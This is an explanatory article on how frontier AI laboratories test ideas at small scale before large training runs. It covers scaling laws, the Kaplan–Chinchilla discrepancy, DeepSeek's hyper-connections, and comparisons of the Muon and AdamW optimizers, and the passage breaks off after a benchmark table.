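# Research bottlenecks in frontier AI laboratories: choosing ideas, testing them at small scale, and rationing compute

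## How a laboratory tests an idea before training a large model

Frontier AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, that train the largest and most capable AI models. Their main product is the language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions slightly. The average error of those predictions is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

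Researchers at these companies keep proposing changes, such as another way to wire the layers, a stricter filter for the training data, or a new algorithm for adjusting the parameters. The direct way to test whether a change helps a large model is to train the model with and without it, but no laboratory can afford to do this for more than a few ideas. Laboratories therefore try an idea on small models first and move it to larger ones if it does well. This series of runs is an experiment ladder, and its top rung is the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Every stage takes up chips and researchers' time, and a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

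### What a run costs

Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or else in hours of chip time or in dollars. For training they use a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks ("experts"). For these, N counts only the parameters used for a given token.

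A larger model needs more data to make use of its size. If data grows in proportion to parameters, doubling the model also doubles the data, so training takes four times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. (Their sizes go up by doublings, so the "1 billion" model is eight times the size of the 134-million model and takes 64 times the compute.) The same compute is enough for 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip.

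Those small runs are worth having only if their results carry over. The usual tool for carrying them over is a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to the results of many runs and then extend to larger ones. The most common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with A is the penalty for finite model size, and the term with B is the penalty for finite data. The exponents a and b set how fast each penalty shrinks. If a is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the size penalty, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. The constants E, A, B, a and b all come from the fit.

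For a fixed compute budget C, the best split between parameters N and tokens D is where aA/N^a equals bB/D^b, because shifting compute from one to the other no longer helps. At that split, the amount by which the loss exceeds E falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate to larger budgets.

Even when the formula is right, predictions from small runs can go wrong because the hyperparameters are poorly chosen or because the predictions extend too far beyond the data. Hyperparameters are the training settings that the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters). Their best values change with model size, and bad settings can make a good idea look bad. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not fit a usable law,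 but with 256 they got an accurate one. They also fitted the law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart far from it, largely because the estimates of E varied so much.

Some laboratories keep a permanent setup for running the ladder of small test runs. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Inclusion AI's Ling 2.0 models, describes one called a "wind tunnel". The team first used nearly a thousand runs, the largest at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to learn how the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of data per correction) change with compute. With those curves established, the team estimates that validating a new idea takes about 1% of the compute of a full training run, so validating a hundred ideas would take about as much compute as the final run.

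### One idea on its way up

Laboratories keep most of their tests private, so outsiders can rarely follow an idea from proposal to large training run. Hyper-connections are an exception. Researchers at ByteDance published the proposal, and DeepSeek tested it at a larger scale, repaired it, and then trained a very large model with the repaired version. This example is unrepresentative because the idea succeeded, and failed ideas are seldom documented this well.

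A language model passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In nearly all designs, each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, so the original signal can travel through the whole stack unchanged. This is called a residual connection. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping several parallel copies of the list and letting the model learn how strongly to mix them at each layer. One motive was that the inputs to neighbouring layers become very similar in ordinary models, which suggests that the deeper layers may contribute little.

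The smallest test of hyper-connections used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers ran ablations, tests that change one part of a design at a time. With a single copy of the hidden state, the loss was slightly worse than the baseline's 2.811. Two copies lowered it to 2.802, four to 2.781, and eight only to 2.778, so four became the default. The ablations also showed no sudden spikes in the loss. In a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters, training converged 1.8 times faster with hyper-connections than without. Researchers call this kind of factor a compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much an improvement reduces the compute needed for the same performance.

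Tests at this size take little compute, but the differences they measure are small and the results can be noisy. On some benchmarks, scores moved by more than 20% between neighbouring snapshots of the same model, and Zhu and colleagues left those benchmarks out of their analysis.

DeepSeek's researchers tested the design on a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion total parameters. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss surged unexpectedly around step 12,000 of 50,000. The researchers traced the surge to the learned mixing. The model multiplies a signal by one mixing matrix after another, and nothing in the original design keeps the total amplification near 1. They measured a peak of about 3,000.

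A small model might not show this problem because it has fewer layers and a shorter training run. The 27B model has 30 layers with two mixing steps each, so the signal is multiplied 60 times, and an average gain of 14% per step is enough to reach 3,000. In DeepSeek's 3B test model, which has 12 layers, the same gain per step would multiply the signal by only about 25. The 27B model had also processed some 63 billion tokens by step 12,000, while the whole 3B run used 39 billion.

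Despite the surge, the 27B model with unrepaired hyper-connections finished training ahead of the ordinary baseline on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues list. Somebody who looked only at the scores would have approved it for a larger run. DeepSeek had to judge whether a far larger model would also recover from such a surge, and chose to repair the design first.

The repair requires each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to 1. Mixing then takes weighted averages, which cannot amplify a signal, and the product of any number of such matrices has the same property. In practice, an approximation in the implementation lets the gain drift to about 1.6. At 27B, the repaired version's final loss was 0.021 below the baseline's, and its advantage shrank only slightly between 3B and 27B.

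It also slowed training in a way that a FLOP count doesn't show. With four copies, the extra arithmetic is negligible, but the chips read about ten times as much data from memory to maintain the residual connections. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom low-level code that reduced the extra training time to 6.7%.

The 6ND rule gives a rough price for each rung:

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
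|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 3B | 0.61 billion | 39 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Xie and colleagues, 9B | 1.66 billion | 105 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| Zhu and colleagues, 1B | 1 billion | 500 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Xie and colleagues, 27B | 4.14 billion | 262 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| Zhu and colleagues, 7B | 7 billion | 500 billion | 2.1 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, final run | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

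ByteDance's 7B run, which its researchers also counted as a success, used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek's 27B test. So using more compute does not guarantee that a run will expose a given fault. Depth, architecture and length of training, which are all loosely called "scale", may each matter separately.

The run in the last row takes about 1,500 times as much compute as the 27B test. A laboratory can narrow such a gap with a derisking run, a large trial used to find problems before the final run. Xie and colleagues mention larger in-house experiments that agreed with their results, but they publish no curves from those experiments.

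*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the finished model, describes a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters that uses the repaired design, with the same four copies as in the small tests. Training was still unstable, but for a different reason. Loss spikes kept coming back, and the engineers linked them to extreme values in the expert layers. The mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. Returning to an earlier snapshot helped only for a while.

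Capping the extreme values worked, and so did temporarily using a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts whenever a spike appeared. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why.

A final run is also a poor way to measure what a single idea contributed. DeepSeek-V4 introduced two new attention mechanisms (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another) and a new optimizer along with the repaired hyper-connections, so its better scores show only that the combination works. The 27B comparison is still the best published evidence of what the hyper-connections contribute on their own.

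### GPT-4's predicted loss

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration that small runs can predict a large one. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In this version a, b and c are fitted constants, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run had started and used none of its partial results. The loss in question was on the company's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction came out very close.

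OpenAI also tried to predict a more practical result, how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It based these predictions on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

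OpenAI was reporting its own success and withheld the model's size and compute, but the result is still impressive. Every point on the curve came from models trained by the same method, so the curve showed only how that method would scale. A laboratory choosing among ideas has to compare methods. With two methods, a researcher has to extend two curves and compare them far beyond the data, where small errors in each fit can change which method looks better.

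### Choosing under imperfect information

Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said in the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* that many researchers have long lists of ideas. The hard part, he said, is paring the list down "under very imperfect information" and then working out why an idea that should have helped did not. Douglas worked mostly on making models run efficiently, with some pre-training on the side, so he was describing his colleagues' work as much as his own.

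Douglas himself pointed to the GPT-4 curve. He said the information is imperfect because nobody knows whether a trend will hold. Trends have held very well for some architectures and some changes, but for others the line tails off, and things that help small models can hurt large ones. Researchers therefore guess from the trend lines and from their sense of what is likely to matter. Technical reports show readers only the trends that held.

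He concluded from this that a team putting all its compute into small experiments could keep finding improvements for a long time while drifting away from anything that works at full size. The team therefore has to keep doing large runs to learn where its trends stop holding. Those runs take chips away from the experiments, so every pre-training team has to decide how to divide its chips between the two.

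Douglas said that compute and research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing before the evidence is in, limited his team more than engineering effort did. He guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program perhaps five times faster. He thought more people would also help, but found it hard to see how an organization could use many more of them well. By contrast, Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck on his own team.

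Compute, people and judgment could each limit how fast research moves, and their effects are hard to separate. Developing hyper-connections took all three: chips for three versions of a 27B model, engineers who could write the low-level code, and someone willing to repair a design that already beat the baseline.

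## Kaplan and Chinchilla: a scaling law from small models that misdirected large ones

Researchers also use scaling laws to decide how large a model should be and how much text to train it on. OpenAI published the first influential answer in 2020, but it was based on small models and was wrong at large scale. Over the next two years, several laboratories trained models that were too large for their amount of training text.

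### OpenAI's rule of 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embeddings, a table that holds one list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs made 250,000 updates, each on a batch of about half a million tokens. Their learning rate climbed during the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell gradually to zero.

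The loss followed smooth power laws. To find the best use of a fixed budget, the researchers fitted it to model size N and the number of updates S:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

N_c and S_c are fitted constants, and S is adjusted to the number of steps that training with very large batches would need. The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so extra training soon brings little improvement and most additional compute should go to a larger model. The estimated best model size was proportional to C^0.73, and the best amount of data to C^0.27. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger, train it on 1.9 times as much text, and stop well before the loss levels off.

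*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict other exponents in the same work, by which doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters. But those exponents describe models with unlimited data or unlimited size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that under a fixed budget, "Big models may be more important than big data."

The exponent matters because developers apply it over a large range of compute. If compute rises a thousandfold, C^0.73 gives a model 155 times larger and C^0.5 gives one 32 times larger, so an error of 0.23 in the exponent makes the model about 4.9 times too large. The dataset is too small by the same factor, because it grows 6.5 times instead of 32. Over a tenfold rise in compute, the same error would make the model only 1.7 times too large. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, had more than a hundred times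 as many parameters as the largest model used to derive the rule.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Most of these models read about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give the figures:

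| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

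Developers didn't follow the rule exactly. For Gopher's compute, it gives nearly 500 billion parameters, but DeepMind built a smaller model.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained a range of sizes for four different lengths each and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget after too few tokens, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. Third, they fitted the formula from the previous section, which has separate penalties for finite size and finite data.

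The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate. For Gopher's compute budget, they gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. It also beat MT-NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on three of the four common-sense benchmarks for which both had scores.

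The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a better variant of the optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a different mix of the same data. Its larger training set was also more likely to include test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its scores on predicting text. They compared only two large runs, with none at intermediate sizes. Still, it's hard to see how those smaller changes could account for ten points on BIG-bench.

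### Why the small models misled OpenAI

Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result and then removed its faults one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web datasets. After each correction they fitted the exponent again:

| Training and analysis | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's recipe | 0.86 | 0.84 |
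| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88. They knew that their fixed batch size was wasteful for some models, and a theoretical adjustment for this lowered the exponent to 0.73.

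The largest correction was to count the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left it out of both size and compute. Among the models that Porian and colleagues trained, this layer accounts for roughly 10% of the compute for the larger ones but roughly 90% for the smallest, so the counted part of a model grows faster than the whole. If the best size and the best amount of data both double, compute quadruples, and the exponent relating size to compute is 0.5. But if the counted size triples over the same range, the counted compute rises sixfold, and the exponent appears to be log 3 / log 6, or 0.61.

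Every model had a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For the small models, this was at least as long as their entire ideal training run. They needed extra text to get past the warmup, which inflated the best amount of data at low compute budgets. Because of this, data needs seemed to grow slowly with compute, and the rest of the growth was attributed in the fit to model size. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens for each model equal to its number of parameters.

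Learning rate decay, which DeepMind's researchers had suspected, was not the main cause of the discrepancy. OpenAI's learning rate took 131 billion tokens to fall to zero, so it had hardly dropped when losses were measured early in a run, and those losses were higher than they needed to be. But when Porian and colleagues matched the schedule to each run, the exponent barely changed. They later obtained the DeepMind result with a constant learning rate.

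The remaining discrepancy came from tuning. With half a million tokens per batch, a small model on its ideal budget gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. When the researchers chose the batch size, learning rate and an optimizer setting separately for each model size, the exponent was close to 0.5.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation. They assumed DeepMind's fitted formula was correct, used it to simulate training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, and left the embeddings out of both model size and compute. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

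The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88 and so had more to explain. Both found that counting matters and that decay does not. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on warmup and tuning because they used real runs at roughly OpenAI's original scale, with about a thousand times the compute that Pearce and Song used. How much counting matters is still disputed, since Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that tuning matters far more.

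All three faults affect small models most. As a model grows, its last layer becomes a negligible share of the total, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to training, and the loss depends less on exact settings. The errors were therefore largest in OpenAI's smallest runs, and they skewed the slope of the line that developers extended to GPT-3's size and beyond.

Experiments on small models could have produced the right answer. One of the corrected scaling experiments by Porian and colleagues, including its tuning runs, used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Gopher's compute. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, its results gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. But these researchers knew which answer they were trying to reproduce and could keep looking for faults until they got it, while nobody in 2020 had a reason to keep looking.

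### A mistake in DeepMind's fit

DeepMind's work also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 245 runs from the positions and colors of dots in one of DeepMind's charts and repeated the third of DeepMind's three methods. The published constants fitted this data badly and implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gave about 20, which was the ratio DeepMind had used and roughly what its other two methods supported.

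The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers too small. This also explains the very narrow uncertainty range they had reported for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take around 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print introduced a further error, shifting the data penalty by about 13%.

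The error in the published formula did not harm Chinchilla itself, because DeepMind had two other estimates and chose a size at the upper end of the range. A laboratory that applied only the formula to its own compute budget would have trained too small a model on too much text.

Other scaling-law fits are fragile too. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often omit details needed to replicate their conclusions. In its experiments, changes to the training setup and fitting procedure alone could alter the resulting law considerably. The survey offers a checklist for reporting but no fitting procedure, since none is known to guarantee a good fit. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey also found that laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. The corrected experiments of Porian and colleagues relied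 partly on models that small, so careful tuning can evidently overcome the problem in some cases.

### What the error cost, and why it stayed hidden

Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, one can estimate that a model with a better balance of size and data would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute, Gopher's with half, and MT-NLG's with a third. These figures are rough because they treat all three models as if DeepMind had trained them on its own data. The formula also works poorly for models with very few tokens per parameter, which makes the figure for MT-NLG the least certain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) credit the correction with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency, assuming developers had followed OpenAI's rule.

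The waste continues after training for as long as a company runs the model, because Gopher uses about four times as much compute as Chinchilla to generate each token.

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules were hard to tell apart at small scale. Both give about 1 billion parameters for a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a size within the range OpenAI tested. Moderate errors in model size also have little effect. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

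DeepMind compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where OpenAI's recommends 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's 2.86 billion. The smaller model performed better, but the corrected formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.01. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02, so a single pair of runs at that scale could easily have favored the larger model. At Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, the two recommended sizes differ by a factor of seven.

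Porian and colleagues found that two of the faults nearly cancelled in OpenAI's main chart, which plots loss against compute. Poor settings made the small models' losses too high, and omitting the last layer from the count made their compute look too low. The curve with both faults lies almost on top of the corrected one, so a researcher checking whether loss fell as expected would have found that it did, even though the advice on model size was wrong.

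The 2020 paper contained warnings. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they might have failed to tune some setting with an important effect on scaling. They also noticed that the data in their rule grew too slowly to support the predicted loss, so two of their laws contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the amount of compute later used to train MT-NLG. They concluded that the laws must break down by that point, but rather than inferring that large models needed more data, they speculated that models might by then have learned everything reliable that text could teach them.

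The large models also did not look like failures. A company usually trains its largest model only once, and if that model outperforms everything before it, nobody sees that the same compute could have produced a better one. Showing this at full scale meant paying for a second run that used as much compute as the first. DeepMind did this after more than 400 smaller runs had given it a specific alternative to test.

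### Choosing size and data since Chinchilla

Training on twenty tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that serves a model to many users also pays for every answer. It can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the rule suggests, a practice Porian and colleagues described as increasingly common by 2024. The best ratio also varies with the data. DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that better text favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues could not reproduce this on one of the same datasets and suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text.

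Newer laboratory reports describe both careful tuning and long training runs. Inclusion AI's 2025 wind tunnel for Ling 2.0 started with the kind of tuning runs whose absence had distorted the results from OpenAI's smallest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter but only about 21 per total parameter. DeepMind derived its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter from models that use all their parameters on every token, so it is unclear which of these two ratios to compare with 20.

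## Muon and the Transformer: gains that shrink or grow with scale

OpenAI's rule for model size wasted almost no compute at small budgets and a lot at large ones. The value of a single idea can change with scale too, so Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

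Suppose that under both methods the loss falls towards the same irreducible loss E as a power of compute, with L − E = AC^(−p) for the old method and L − E = BC^(−q) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If p and q are equal, the gain is constant, so the gain measured in a small test also holds for a large model. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks, and beyond some budget it drops below 1 and the new method wastes compute. A test at a single size measures the gain at only one point, so it can't distinguish these three cases.

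The gain from Muon, an optimizer that several laboratories now use, may shrink with scale, though the evidence conflicts. The Transformer's advantage over the network it replaced is the clearest known example of a gain that grows with scale.

### What an optimizer does

After each batch, the training software computes a gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall as each parameter increases. The optimizer is the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. But gradients can differ greatly in size between parameters, so a multiple that suits one parameter may be far too small for another.

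AdamW, for years the standard choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter w: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Its update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term with λ, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Dividing by √v cancels most of the differences in gradient size, so all parameters move at a similar pace.

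AdamW handles each parameter separately, although most parameters in a language model belong to large matrices. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. It keeps one running average M of the gradient matrix, which one can factor as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

U and V contain directions in the layer's outputs and inputs, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how strongly the update acts along each direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the layer learns mostly along those directions. Muon sets all the singular values to about 1, so the update becomes approximately UVᵀ. Computing the factors exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

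Muon takes less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two, but it takes more arithmetic. Its updates also require whole matrices, which is awkward when a large model is spread over many chips. AdamW still updates the embeddings, the last layer and the parameters that do not form matrices.

### What remained after tuning the baseline

Developers of new optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. A common baseline took its learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with well-chosen settings could therefore have shown a twofold gain over this baseline without being any better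 than a well-tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training runs used between one and eight times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. At the three smaller sizes, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that its extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

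Tuning each optimizer separately matters for a fair comparison because good settings for one can be bad for another. Lion, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1.

The researchers measured each optimizer's gain by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and estimating how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimizer gained more than about 1.4-fold. Muon and similar matrix-based methods gained up to 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters, about 1.3-fold at the next two sizes, and 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, Muon no longer had a clear lead over NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. Muon's lower loss also did not come with a higher average score on ten common benchmarks, where it scored 66.98% and AdamW scored 67.15%.

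Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and extrapolated them to 7 billion parameters. The fit predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at that size with 20 tokens per parameter.

That prediction is weak evidence. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model's longest run, a 1.1-fold gain corresponds to a difference in loss of less than 0.01, according to a rough estimate from DeepMind's published formula. The tuning procedure ignored improvements of up to 0.003, so leftover tuning errors could noticeably change the estimated gain. Extending the trend to a model six times larger magnifies those errors.

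The gain from the matrix-based optimizers fell as models grew, but for a given model size it rose with the amount of data. Two runs with the same compute can therefore show different gains. The prediction for 7 billion parameters assumes 20 tokens per parameter, while recent open mixture-of-experts models use several hundred per active parameter, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026).

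A laboratory can also rank optimizers wrongly by comparing them too early in training. Their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls near the end. Stopping the runs halfway saves compute but may favor the optimizer that would have finished with the higher loss.

### Muon at Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had published a much more favorable estimate in February 2025. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that Muon could match AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency.

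They had also seen Muon's advantage shrink as they trained larger models on more tokens, and they found two faults in the original method. One was that it used no weight decay, so the weights and layer outputs kept growing until they left the range in which the 16-bit number format used for training is precise. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

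The other fault was that Muon's step size depended on the shape of the matrix. The typical entry of the update UVᵀ has size √(1/max(r,c)), where r and c are the numbers of rows and columns, so making the longer side four times as long halves the step. Without a correction, the largest matrices in a wide model learn too slowly. Moonshot multiplies each update by 0.2√max(r,c), which removes the dependence on shape and makes the steps about as large as AdamW's. Muon can then use the same learning rate and weight decay as AdamW.

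So at least part of the shrinkage came from faults that Moonshot could fix. But Wen and colleagues used weight decay and tuned Muon carefully, and they still saw its gain shrink.

The two estimates remain hard to reconcile. Wen and colleagues criticize Moonshot for sharing hyperparameters between the optimizers, using intermediate snapshots, and testing only at the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. But Moonshot transferred settings from AdamW to Muon, which would normally put Muon at a disadvantage, so a weak baseline doesn't obviously explain Moonshot's larger gain.

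Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Its training compute was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 2,000 times that of the largest run by Wen and colleagues.

At this scale, Muon caused a new problem in the attention layers, where every token has a query vector and a key vector. The product of one token's query with another's key, called an attention logit, determines how much the first token draws on the second. These logits grew explosively. Soft-capping, a standard remedy, squeezes large logits below a ceiling. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes on the report, explains that this wasn't enough because the query-key products grow too large before the cap is applied. According to Kimi,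 the Moonshot team that built the model, normalizing the queries and keys was also inadequate.

The team's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the software compares the largest attention logit with a threshold and derives a scaling factor s from the two. It multiplies the query weights by s^α and the key weights by s^(1−α), which multiplies every logit by s. The exponent α controls how the correction is divided between the queries and keys. Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip and reports no loss spikes during the whole training run.

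This is good evidence that Muon can train a very large model stably, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison.

### Larger tests in 2026

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia made the direct comparison at an intermediate scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained two mixture-of-experts designs with each optimizer. One had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 35 times the compute of the largest run by Wen and colleagues.

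| Benchmark score (%) | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon, same batch size | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon, double batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 54.45 | 58.19 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
| Coding, average | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common sense, average | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

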